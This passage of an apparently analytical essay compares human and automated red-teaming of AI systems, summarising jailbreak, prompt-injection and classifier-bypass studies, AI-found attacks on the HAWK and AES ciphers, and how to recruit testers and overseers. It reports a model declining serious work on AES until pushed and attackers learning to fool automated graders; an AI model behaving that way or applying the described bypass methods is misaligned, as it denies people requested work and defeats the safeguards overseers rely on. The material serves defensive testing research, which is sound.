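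Experts and outsiders should also be paid the same, with a fixed hourly rate and a bonus for each new weakness. The hourly rate keeps people from abandoning difficult ideas too soon, and the bonus gives them a reason to keep looking after they find one weakness. The instructions should make clear that strange inputs are welcome, because a doctor may otherwise feel obliged to ask only the questions a doctor would ask.

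Each participant would test two systems in random order: a new one with no earlier public testing, and one whose developers had already fixed the weaknesses found in a previous round. People who know machines well may do best on the new system simply because they already know tricks that usually work. If they lose their lead on the patched system, they knew old weaknesses but weren't especially good at finding new ones. This distinction matters because patched versions of KataGo beat the attacks they had trained on but then lost to new ones.

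Graders shouldn't know which group a report came from. They would first have to agree on borderline cases, then rerun each input several times to check that the failure repeats. Specialists would separately score how serious each failure is.

The organisers should also merge duplicates before counting. Suppose every expert finds the same three weaknesses, while each member of the public finds one that no other member finds. Each expert has found three times as many weaknesses, but ten experts have found only three between them, while ten members of the public have found ten. The trial should therefore report how many different weaknesses a team of one, five or twenty people from each group would find, and what each team would cost. A company could use those figures to weigh the advantage of more people against that of more skill.

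Such a trial is affordable. With about 63 people per group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between an average of three weaknesses found per person and an average of two, assuming a standard deviation of two in both groups. If each person in three groups of that size worked 20 hours, the total would be 3,780 hours. At $50 an hour, that is $189,000 before bonuses and grading, slightly more than the $171,800 in prizes at Gray Swan's contest with the AI Security Institute. Virologists and lawyers would probably want a higher rate.

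## Do human testers still find what automated attackers miss?

Hiring people to search for weaknesses makes sense only if a program can't find the same ones for a few hundred dollars. In 2024, people seemed to be well ahead of automated attackers at breaking the safeguards on language models. By mid-2026, automated attackers had overtaken them at some of these tasks. But people had nearly always told these programs what to look for, so their success rates don't show whether they would have found a failure that nobody had listed.

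### Six programs against experienced testers

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues had human testers and automated attack programs try to get four versions of a small Llama model to comply with the same 240 harmful requests. Each version had a different defence. Most of the human testers had tested at least three leading language models before those models were released. Up to three testers tried each request, with 30 minutes each and no information about the others' attempts.

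On three of the defences, people's success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined, counting a request as an automated success if any of the six managed it. A successful human attack took 13 to 17 minutes on average. The fourth defence had stopped every automated attack its developers tried, but people broke it 70.4% of the time. They succeeded less often against another defence that had done worse against programs, so a good score against automated attacks was a poor guide to how a defence would do against people.

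The comparison favoured people because they could hold a conversation with the model, whereas the programs had to succeed with a single message. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one message, so part of the human advantage came from being able to send several. Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing the two success rates.

The human testers also attacked a model from which developers had tried to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. The testers had no technical training in biosecurity and found 30 minutes too short, so the researchers lifted the time limit and stopped after 240 hours of work in total. The testers still beat the six programs by 25.6 points, but they succeeded less often than on the ordinary requests. The researchers suspect that attackers need specialist knowledge to recover highly technical information. If so, domain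 experts would help find this kind of weakness as well as judge it.

Automated attackers of the time also lacked variety. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that they often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. Many depended on templates written by people. An early exception was the system in *RedAgent* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which attacked custom chatbots by first identifying each one's purpose and then choosing a harmful request to suit it. The system found 60 serious flaws in 60 popular chatbots, using about two queries per flaw.

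### Results in both directions in 2025

Researchers who propose a defence usually test it against existing attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead adapted its attacks to each of 12 published defences. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against one defence, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

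The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 entrants, who succeeded in every case. On a selected subset of the scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the entrants 100%. The 100% is for the entrants as a group, so it doesn't show that a typical entrant did better than the automated search.

Nasr and colleagues explain why programs had trouble attacking language models. An image is a grid of numbers, so a program can change each number slightly and measure whether the change helps. Simple programs that do this fool image classifiers far more reliably than any person could. A word can't be changed slightly in the same way, and replacing it may alter a model's behaviour unpredictably. The researchers wrote that people were often the stronger attackers of language models "at this moment in time".

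Data from Crucible, a testing website run by the security company Dreadnode, suggested the opposite. Its users try to make protected language models reveal a secret or break some other rule. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users. They solved the challenge 69.5% of the time when they automated at least part of an attack, compared with 47.6% when they did everything by hand.

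Much of the difference may come from persistence. Automated sessions averaged about 470 attempts, while manual sessions averaged eight. Across the site, about 2% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had that chance, a session of eight attempts would succeed about 15% of the time, and a session of 470 would almost always succeed. One automated session succeeded only after 613 failed attempts, and few people would have kept typing for that long.

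But "automated" here means that a user wrote or ran a program, and users chose whether to do so. Those who could were probably better attackers anyway. The researchers' first rules for sorting sessions labelled any session of ten requests or fewer as manual, so a user who lost interest after five minutes normally counted as a failed manual attack. The same rules also counted the easiest successes as manual. Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes and automated ones 11.6, but users had little reason to write a program for a puzzle they could solve by hand in two minutes.

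Mulla and colleagues at Dreadnode recommend combining human creativity with automation, but their own figures give this limited support. Users who automated everything solved 76.9% of their challenges, while those who also worked by hand solved 63.1%. The second group may have had harder challenges, since a user who fails with one method has a reason to try the other.

In both studies, people still designed the attack. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, left most of the design to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They told four of these to jailbreak nine other models in ten-turn conversations, with no further help. For 68 of 70 harmful requests, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced an answer that the grading models gave the highest harm score.

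The overall figure of 97% hides large differences among both attackers and targets. As an attacker, DeepSeek-R1 got a fully harmful answer from at least one target for 90% of the requests, while Qwen3 235B did so for 13%. Qwen3 often told the target its tactics, and sometimes began trying to prevent the jailbreak. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave a fully harmful answer to 90% of the requests and Claude 4 Sonnet to 3%.

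Nobody compared these attackers with people. The attackers mostly used tactics listed in their instructions, and Hagendorff and colleagues saw little creativity beyond that. The study is good evidence that someone with no jailbreaking skill could get a model to do it for them, but much weaker evidence that a model would find something an experienced jailbreaker had missed.

### Trained attackers in 2026

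Jailbreaking by hand has become slower. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours in six months, although the UK AI Security Institute could still break every system it tested. At seven hours per jailbreak, even a large team will not find many.

One of the hardest targets was Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, on which the public had spent 3,700 hours in 2025 and found one universal jailbreak. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described an automated attack that also found one. Anthropic confirmed that it would have met the standard in its bounty programme. The attack worked on OpenAI's classifier for GPT-5 as well. The institute scored answers to dangerous biology questions by checking them for specific technical details:

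| | Anthropic's classifiers | OpenAI's classifier for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 68% | 75.6% |
| Average of the best score in 50 tries at each question | 80.4% | 94.3% |
| Queries used to develop the attack | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of those queries | $330 | $210 |

The first column includes some extra work on the wording of the questions, without which the average was 25.5%.

The $330 is far less than the $55,000 in prizes that Anthropic had paid for its public challenge, but it leaves out the months that the institute's researchers spent inventing the method. A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. The program also attacked only the classifiers. To get past the refusals of the model behind them, which the institute says is much easier, it used a jailbreak that a person had found. The companies had also agreed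 not to ban the institute's accounts, although hundreds of thousands of queries would normally attract attention.

People were still essential to this attack, but they no longer wrote the prompts. They had to know how classifiers behave and how to build a program that would exploit that behavior. This takes considerable machine-specific skill, which most of the hobbyists who jailbroke ChatGPT in 2022 would not have had.

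OpenAI went further and trained a language model to be an attacker. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, whose training used about as much computation as some of the company's largest training runs of this type. GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, which means trying to make a model follow instructions it should ignore. It earned a reward for each valid attack on a varied group of defending models, which were also learning to resist it while finishing their own tasks. KataGo's adversary, by contrast, had trained against a frozen opponent.

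OpenAI compared GPT-Red, its automated attacker, with people by recreating the scenarios from a 2025 contest. According to the company's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), the system found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while people found one in 13%. An early version had also discovered a class of attack that was new to OpenAI and worked against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. This discovery is probably the best evidence so far against the old complaint that automated attackers only repeat what people have taught them.

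Some of GPT-Red's advantage came from practice. It could try an attack on the target, study the response and revise. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched people when it had to produce a single attack, and did better when it could experiment on the target first. GPT-Red had also learned in training how models like GPT-5.1 fail, and few human contestants had probably had as much experience with one family of models. This advantage is useful to a company that wants to find weaknesses, but it makes the contest a poor measure of human ingenuity.

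A bigger problem is that OpenAI's announcement doesn't include how often human testers break GPT-5.6 Sol after GPT-Red has stopped succeeding. A company needs that figure to decide whether to keep its human testers. OpenAI trained the model on GPT-Red's attacks, and it now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, meaning those that come from the user. Human testers may still find attacks that work, since patched versions of KataGo still lost to new ones.

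GPT-Red is weak at attacks that need a back-and-forth conversation or use images, and OpenAI plans to keep using human testers alongside it. Li and colleagues' human testers had their advantage in conversations in 2024, but Hagendorff and colleagues' automated attackers did fairly well in them without special training. The gap seems to result more from what OpenAI chose to train than from a lasting limit on automation, so planning a career around it would be unwise.

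### HAWK and the cipher that seemed too well studied

Hardly anyone has studied the safeguards on language models for long, so outperforming the people who test them may not be very hard. Cryptography is a tougher comparison. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a mathematical way to check who sent a message, designed to resist quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) names Leiden researcher Léo Ducas as one of HAWK's designers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard, and candidates are published so that experts can try to break them. It had survived two rounds of review over two years.

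Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much better attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength, so keys would have to be twice as long for the same security. For a small version of the scheme, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but doubling the keys would have removed much of HAWK's appeal. According to The Hacker News (2026), HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the day after the result was published.

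The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, the regular grids of points on which HAWK is based. The researcher mostly managed the project, for example by giving advice on how to keep track of ideas. A machine and a non-specialist appeared to have beaten the specialists.

The specialists had come close, though. Earlier work had proved that an attack on HAWK would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain kind of hidden symmetry in its lattice, but whether anyone could was an open question. Mythos Preview answered that question after reading the published research. One of its agents started on the idea and dismissed it as infeasible, while a second kept going and made it work. Experts had narrowed the search to the right place, so this is a better example of a machine continuing where people had stopped than of expertise leading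 people away from a weakness.

The comparison also wasn't controlled. Nobody knows how many hours the reviewers spent on HAWK, or how many of them would have found the symmetry if someone had paid them $100,000 to look for nothing else.

Anthropic's second result shows more clearly what a person can add. AES is one of the most widely used ciphers, and cryptographers often attack weakened versions of it to learn how secure the full cipher is. Mythos Preview at first declined to make a serious attempt, and its stated reason was that AES was the most-studied cipher of its type and had nothing easy left to find. An expert might well have given the same reason, and the model had presumably learned it from experts' writing.

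An Anthropic researcher working with a model to attack a cipher told it that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting. The model then found some new ideas for attacking a version with six of the usual ten rounds of encryption, and the researcher asked it to try seven. When it proposed switching to a different cipher, the researcher refused. Over the three days before the main discovery, the researcher sent only three substantive messages, all telling the model, in effect, to aim higher. The eventual attack was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one of its kind, though still far too slow to use.

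The two discoveries also differed in how easy they were to check. Anyone could run the HAWK attack and see whether it recovered the key. The attack on AES was too slow to run, so two researchers had to check the argument behind it. The model had found the attack in a week, but they took nearly a month to convince themselves that it was right. Anthropic says they weren't experts in cryptography. An expert might have been much quicker, and checking the attack would have been a better use of an expert's time than searching for it.

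### What people still add

Programs can test far more requests than people can. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of two Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests, using four families of automated attack. If one person spent half an hour on each request, as Li and colleagues' testers could, testing a single model would take 3,913 hours.

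The number of attempts matters most when a weakness is rare. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge to hack an AI assistant in which all 6,000 attempts failed, and warns that this doesn't guarantee safety against a more sophisticated attacker. Suppose each attempt had a one in 100,000 chance of success. All 6,000 would then fail about 94% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute's program made 660,000 attempts against Anthropic's classifiers. With that many attempts at the same odds, at least one would succeed more than 99% of the time.

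Programs are also good at varying an attack that partly works, and at any task that shows immediately whether an attempt succeeded. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a set of 70 such challenges. The best models solved up to 61% of them and could be more than 5,000 times as efficient as people on the difficult ones. The paper also describes a system in which agents run the tests and a human operator sets the direction.

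It is less certain that the operator has to be human. People chose the aim in nearly all of these exercises. For example, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), experts at the UK AI Security Institute asked a chatbot for help with a biological weapon and, when it refused, used a program to send it thousands of prompts until it answered. That doesn't show that a program couldn't have chosen the question. In 2024, Xu and colleagues' system was already choosing harmful requests to suit each chatbot, although people had listed the general types of harm. In Hagendorff and colleagues' study, a language model generated the 70 requests and people checked them. The AES case is better evidence for a human role, since the model made no serious attempt until somebody urged it on, and it moved to the harder target only when asked. But it is only one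 case, and a later model may not need urging.

The argument that people notice failures nobody listed is stronger in theory than in evidence. GPT-Red gets a reward for achieving a particular aim within set rules. If a chatbot recommended a fatal dose of a medicine during an attack meant to steal a password, the reward wouldn't change. A person reading the conversation would probably stop and report it, as the tester did when a counselling chatbot suggested suicide. But that is an anecdote, and a company could have a second model read every conversation and flag anything alarming. None of these studies compared such a model with human readers.

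Of the three, judging importance has the best support. Automated graders accepted most of the deliberately wrong answers in Wu and colleagues' tests, and biologists found serious errors in plans that looked good to less expert users. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand, because an attacker that learns from an automated grader may learn to fool the grader instead of the target. The month spent on AES is another example. As programs find more weaknesses, the amount of this work will probably increase before it eventually falls.

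### When a company could stop paying people to search

Success rates can't settle the matter, because a program that finds a working attack in 84% of scenarios may still miss the one weakness that matters. It would be more useful to let the program search until it stops finding anything new, and then give the same system to good human testers without showing them its results. They should be free to report anything that worries them, not just failures on a list. If they find h real weaknesses and the program had already found b of them, it has missed a share of roughly

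1 − b / h

of the kind of weakness that people find. If people found 40 and the program had 30 of them, it would have missed a quarter. Even a perfect result leaves some doubt. If people found 60 and the program had all of them, it could still be missing up to about 5%, and specialists would need to check that nothing in that remainder was likely to be catastrophic.

A similar test would work for choosing the aims. The program would list dangers based on a description of the product, and specialists would then try to add serious ones missing from the list. To test judging, specialists would rank the reported failures without seeing the program's ranking, and the company would check whether the differences changed any release decision.

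The company should keep the three results separate, because it might still need people to judge years after it stops needing them to search. It would also need to repeat the tests with each new model, since a model trained against one automated attacker is likely to have different weaknesses left. If human testers added nothing important over several releases, the company could reasonably stop paying them to search.

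## Choosing and organising testers

Until automated attackers can do the whole job, a company has to decide whom to hire, what to ask them to look for and how much to let them see. The four views on who finds weaknesses would lead to different choices:

| | People who know the machine | Automated search | Open contests | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to look for | Failures typical of this kind of system | Anything a program can score | Whatever entrants can break | Mistakes that would do serious harm |
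| Whom to pick | People who have broken similar systems | Engineers who can build attackers | Anyone, then keep the winners | People with a record in the field |
| What access to give | As much as possible, including the model's internals | Huge numbers of queries | The public product | A version without safeguards |
| What to pay for | Time | Computation | Results | Time |

A company can follow a different column for each job, but to choose sensibly it first needs to decide which kind of failure would worry it most.

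### Deciding what to look for

OpenAI starts planning its tests by asking what could go wrong, who would be harmed and who or what would cause the harm. Ahmad and colleagues write that the answers help determine who is on the team. For GPT-4, the company prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned about misleading images and bias. OpenAI's staff usually choose the first areas to test because they have seen the early test results, and outside testers then narrow or widen those areas.

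If staff overlook an area, they are unlikely to recruit testers who know about it. OpenAI therefore gives some testers open-ended instructions. Outside testers have found odd failures, such as GPT-4o unintentionally imitating the user's voice.

Other organisations define the search much more narrowly. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who test generative AI or work closely with testers. One, who had helped test a government chatbot, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. Such a list makes the work easy to divide and check, but a harmful answer that avoids all the listed words will pass.

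Researchers often reuse other people's collections of test prompts. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse such collections. Ten reused existing collections and usually accepted the definitions of harm that came with them. One interviewee noticed that a collection with more than 100 harmful actions mostly repeated the same ones in different words.

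In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind gave 225 testers randomly generated instructions to spread their efforts more deliberately. Each set specified a rule to make the model break, how aggressive to be and a type of use to imitate. Some also named a demographic group to target. Testers chose their own topics within these limits. They produced 8,360 conversations, spread fairly evenly across the groups the researchers wanted to cover.

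The researchers warn that such instructions may make it harder for specialists to use their expertise, and suggest offering the instructions as starting points. This seems right, since experts are useful partly because they know what to ask. A company could use the instructions to direct most of its crowd's time and leave the specialists free to decide what to ask.

### Pairing finders with judges

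Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether it matters who attacks and who judges. For attacks aimed at a particular demographic group, they planned to have members of that group carry out half and other people the rest. The two sets of testers did not differ significantly in success.

In judging, by contrast, people from the targeted group decided that the model had probably or definitely broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other judges. They were more likely to object to indirect references and to supposedly flattering stereotypes. For the stereotypes rule, the gap was only three percentage points, which could easily be chance.

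The judges' backgrounds affected whether they saw a failure, although the testers' backgrounds made no visible difference to whether they could cause one. This is what one would expect if finding and judging failures are separate skills. However, belonging to a group isn't a professional qualification, and without an answer key, seeing failures at a higher rate doesn't prove better judgement.

DeepMind applied the same idea to professional knowledge. Medical professionals judged conversations about medical rules, and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs. Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If they differed by two points or more, a third person with the same kind of background read both explanations and gave another verdict. Anthropic's three chemists disagreed widely about how much Claude Mythos 5.1 had helped them. Their judgments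 might have been more informative if a fourth chemist had weighed their reasons.

Many testers work without such judges. All of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviewees had backgrounds in computer science, and none had red-teamed with experts from other fields. One said that judging instructions for making poison gas takes a professional. Most interviewees were academics and only three worked in industry, so the study doesn't show that large AI companies neglect experts.

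Experts can also misjudge how people will use a machine. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees, who worked on a therapy chatbot, had invited psychologists to advise on it. The psychologists recommended standard questionnaires, which work well enough in a clinic but often confused or annoyed users when the chatbot sent them. The company then shortened the questionnaires. A psychologist working with someone who had watched people use the chatbot might have noticed the problem sooner.

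Finders and judges should therefore work at the same time, so that a judge's remarks can guide the next attack. When a finder discovers that the hospital chatbot omits a warning if a nurse misspells a drug's name, a pharmacist could immediately suggest other drugs for which a missing warning would be dangerous. If the pharmacist reads the reports a month later, the finder may already be testing something else.

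### Selecting people by trial task

Companies usually choose experts by their qualifications. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow voluntarily to comply with the AI Act, takes a similar approach. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models. The chapter's examples of suitable qualifications for testing teams include a doctorate, three years' work in a relevant field, and having designed a widely used test. It also says outside evaluators need significant expertise in the risk and experience of testing models.

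These are reasonable requirements for judges, but many good jailbreakers would not meet them. The Melbourne lawyer who topped Gray Swan's original Arena might not have been offered an interview. The Code's examples for testing teams are only indicative, so a company could still put such a person on its own team.

A trial task measures the skill directly, as Russell and colleagues' short test did for recognising AI-written text. But some people will pass a single trial by luck. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are good testers with a 60% chance of finding a weakness in a one-day trial, and the other 900 have a 10% chance. About 60 good testers and 90 others would pass, so 40% of those who passed would be good.

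A second trial on a different system would leave 36 good testers and nine others, raising the share of good testers to 80%. The company would have turned away 64 good testers, but this matters little if it needs only 20 people. It should pay applicants for both days, or people with full-time jobs may not apply.

The main objection is that trials select for knowledge of old weaknesses. Somebody who has memorised popular jailbreaks will do well on an old model but may have no ideas for a new one. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees said a manager had told testers to use their imaginations, because engineers would already have fixed any trick documented online. A trial should therefore use an unreleased or recently patched system. The company could also block each applicant's first successful attack and ask for another.

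Judges need a separate trial, in which the company could give applicants a set of answers containing errors planted by specialists, then count the errors each applicant catches and the correct answers each one rejects. A degree is a good reason to invite someone to this trial, but the company shouldn't accept it in place of a good result.

### Choosing a mix for a team of twenty

Even when experts are better testers than outsiders, a team made up entirely of experts can be a poor choice. Suppose a system has one serious flaw, and there is a 50% chance that it lies where no expert looks. Otherwise, each expert has an independent 20% chance of finding it. The probability that a team of 20 experts finds the flaw is

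0.5 × (1 − 0.8^20) ≈ 49%

Adding more experts hardly helps, because the team can never do better than 50%. Now replace ten of them with outsiders, each of whom has only a 5% chance of finding the flaw, but has that chance wherever it lies:

0.5 × (1 − 0.95^10) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^10 × 0.95^10) ≈ 67%

The first half of the sum covers the case where the flaw is somewhere no expert looks, so only the ten outsiders can find it, and the second half covers the case where anyone can find it.

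Outsiders may also share a blind spot, especially if they learned their tricks from the same forums. The table shows how much this matters. In the second row, there is a 50% chance that no outsider looks where the flaw is, whether or not the experts look there. In the third row, outsiders overlook exactly the same places as experts.

| Outsiders' blind spot | 20 experts | 10 experts, 10 outsiders | 5 experts, 15 outsiders | 20 outsiders |
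|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 67% | 69% | 64% |
| Separate from the experts' | 49% | 56% | 51% | 32% |
| Same as the experts' | 49% | 47% | 42% | 32% |

The even mix is the safest choice here. It is close to the best in the first row, best in the second, and only slightly worse than a team of experts in the third. If outsiders look everywhere that experts do, the even mix beats 20 experts as long as outsiders have more than about a 13% chance of also looking where experts don't.

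The calculation assumes that anyone who causes a failure also recognises it. If outsiders recognise only half the failures they cause, the 67% falls to 57%, which is another reason to have an expert judge their results. The probabilities are invented, and a company would have to estimate its own from earlier tests.

Real testers seem to share blind spots. Weidinger and colleagues compared testers' conversations from their own exercise, Anthropic's crowdworkers and an earlier DEF CON event with conversations that ordinary users had flagged because a model behaved badly. They sorted all the conversations into 20 groups by subject. Advice and recommendations made up 30% of the users' conversations but less than 1% of the testers'. A group about software and image analysis made up 13% of the users' and about 0.1% of the testers'.

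Some of this gap comes from the instructions, because users could flag any kind of bad answer while testers were mostly trying to provoke harmful ones. DeepMind's testers also couldn't upload files. Even so, three quite different groups of testers hardly touched the subjects that produced many of the users' complaints. A fourth group with similar instructions would probably miss them too, so it might be better to recruit a few people who have used the product every day for a month.

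Trial tasks can help a company find testers with different blind spots. It could hire the 20 applicants who together found the largest number of distinct weaknesses, rather than the 20 with the highest individual scores.

### Access and time

Testers who see a model early can tell the developer what it can do before anyone adds safeguards, but their findings may be obsolete by its release. Testers who attack the released product see exactly what users see, but a user may already have found the same weakness. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the right version to test depends on the goal. A virologist judging how much a model knows should have a version with few safeguards, while a jailbreaker needs something close to the final product.

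Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access to the model:

- With black-box access, evaluators can send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words.
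- White-box access lets evaluators examine all of the model's internals and retrain it.

Some argue that deeper access to a system makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability. The attack on the Go program KataGo is a good example, because the adversary consulted KataGo's network throughout its search.

Outside evaluators often get only days to test a model. According to Charnock and colleagues, two of them, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Even 20 days would have been too short for the institute's later attack on Anthropic's classifiers, which took months to invent. But a tester who brings a finished method may need only a few days.

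Under the Code, a company must use qualified outside evaluators before releasing a model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searched early and found nobody suitable. After release, the company must normally give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the one with the fewest safeguards, and publish its criteria for choosing evaluators. The Code requires this access to be "appropriate", which Charnock and colleagues think needs a more precise definition. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026).

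Companies still need their own testers. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says outside assessments complement internal ones but can't replace them, because staff know their systems deeply while outsiders bring independence and specialist skills. The Forum isn't neutral, since its members would have more work or less control if outsiders replaced internal testing, but this division of work seems sensible.

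Knowing a system well can also narrow a tester's search. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model look for bugs that follow from the training, and end up "being less creative". This is one person's opinion, but it resembles what happened to chess masters who had already seen a familiar checkmate. A company could partly avoid this by giving testers no inside information for the first week and full documentation after that.

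### Paying for failures and wanting to hear about them

DeepMind paid its participants for their time so that they had no reason to rush. A company could also pay finders a bonus for each new weakness, provided it sets a higher minimum standard than Anthropic's bounty programme did. Judges should get only an hourly rate, because a bonus for each confirmed failure would give them a reason to confirm too many.

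Bonuses achieve little if managers don't want to hear about failures. Eleven of Ren and colleagues' interviewees described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. By then, fixing a serious flaw can be expensive and delay the release. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day of an exercise that the team should let the defenders win.

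In another project, testers broke into a weather-forecasting system, paused the sensors connected to it, and made it produce fake disaster reports. Managers first thought the reports might be useful for publicity, but later angrily ordered the attacks to stop. The testers had found a flaw in the system's basic design that the defenders could not fix.

Testers often had little power to resist. One team was four part-time interns, and on a government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. More than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience, and large American companies may treat their testers better, but the incentive to avoid bad news just before a release exists everywhere. Testers should report to somebody who isn't responsible for the release date, and before testing starts, the company should write down which findings would delay the release.

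### Testers nobody invited

Many of the people who jailbroke ChatGPT in 2022 had no contract with OpenAI. Such outsiders may fear that reporting a weakness will get them banned or sued for breaking the terms of use. This fear is unlikely to stop criminals, who don't plan to report anything, so legal threats mostly deter the people a company should want to hear from.

The usual proposal is for companies to promise not to ban or sue people who test in good faith, and to provide a place to report failures that aren't ordinary security bugs, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice. Reports should also reach other developers where possible, because the same weakness may exist in several systems, as it did when the attack on KataGo also beat other Go programs.

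Companies that sign the Code promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse private data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. But the promise appears in a passage about evaluators the company has selected, so it probably doesn't protect an outsider who finds a jailbreak. The European Commission lists bug bounties and anonymous reporting channels only as examples of ways to monitor a released model.

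HackerOne launched a framework in January 2026 that aims to give legal clarity to outside researchers, including those who study safety and unexpected behaviour, according to Johnson's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026). The framework is voluntary, so it helps researchers only if the company whose system they are testing adopts it.

Proposed laws in the United States have a similar gap. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), from the Disclose.io blog, finds that none of the ten bills on advanced AI it examines protects security researchers who use AI in their work. A Michigan bill, for example, would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". A cautious developer might respond by blocking researchers whose honest work looks like an attack.

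Legal protection could also give real attackers an excuse, since anyone can claim to be doing research. Conditions like those in the Code help, because someone who steals data or demands money clearly breaks them. The number of reports is a harder problem. One event at DEF CON kept its judges busy all weekend, and a permanent channel would need permanent staff. Companies could start by requiring each report to include the exact input and how often it works.

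### Cost and leaks

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testing is expensive and may be beyond smaller organisations. OpenAI spreads the cost by turning findings into tests it can rerun automatically. For DALL-E 3, it used GPT-4 to generate more prompts from those testers had written, then used them to check later versions. These tests can detect old weaknesses that return, but someone still has to look for new ones.

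In the example above, 20 experts would find the flaw 49% of the time. If an expert costs as much as two outsiders, replacing ten of the experts with 20 outsiders who don't share a blind spot would raise that to 80% for the same money.

The work can harm testers. Ren and colleagues report that most companies offered no formal psychological support to people who had to read or watch disturbing material, and that testers relied on each other. Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent.

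Testers can also leak what they find. A new jailbreak is useful to criminals until the company fixes it, and an evaluator who works for several developers may carry one company's secrets to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of who opened which files, and rooms where people can read documents but not take them away.

Splitting up the work would reduce the danger further. Jailbreakers could practise on harmless questions that the model is instructed to refuse, and only a few vetted specialists would use the successful methods to ask about weapons. The two groups could no longer talk freely, but that is probably worth accepting when testing for weapons risks. A company testing a chatbot for legal or medical mistakes has much less reason to keep them apart.

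## Choosing overseers

Even careful testing leaves some failures for overseers to catch while people are using a system. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list in advance everything an AI agent might do, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions.

Overseers don't choose the inputs, so nearly everything they see is correct. After a thousand good answers, they find it hard to read the next one as if it might be wrong.

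Overseers can also do harm by rejecting good answers. Suppose a machine gets a share w of its answers wrong, and the overseer corrects a share c of those but replaces a share r of the right answers with wrong ones. The overseer then changes overall accuracy by

w·c − (1 − w)·r

If the machine is wrong 1% of the time and the overseer corrects half its errors, overall accuracy falls once the overseer wrongly changes more than about 0.5% of the right answers. If the machine is wrong once in 1,000 answers, the limit is about 0.05%. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. A missed cancer is much worse than a needless second scan, so a hospital should accept many needless rejections for each serious error caught.

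Overseers may also miss errors because of automation bias, which strictly means accepting a machine's suggestion against one's own evidence. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation. A clinician who has no opinion and follows a usually reliable machine isn't biased in this sense, although the patient may be no better off if the machine is wrong.

### Specialists and wrong suggestions

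In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard breast imaging scale. The radiologists saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

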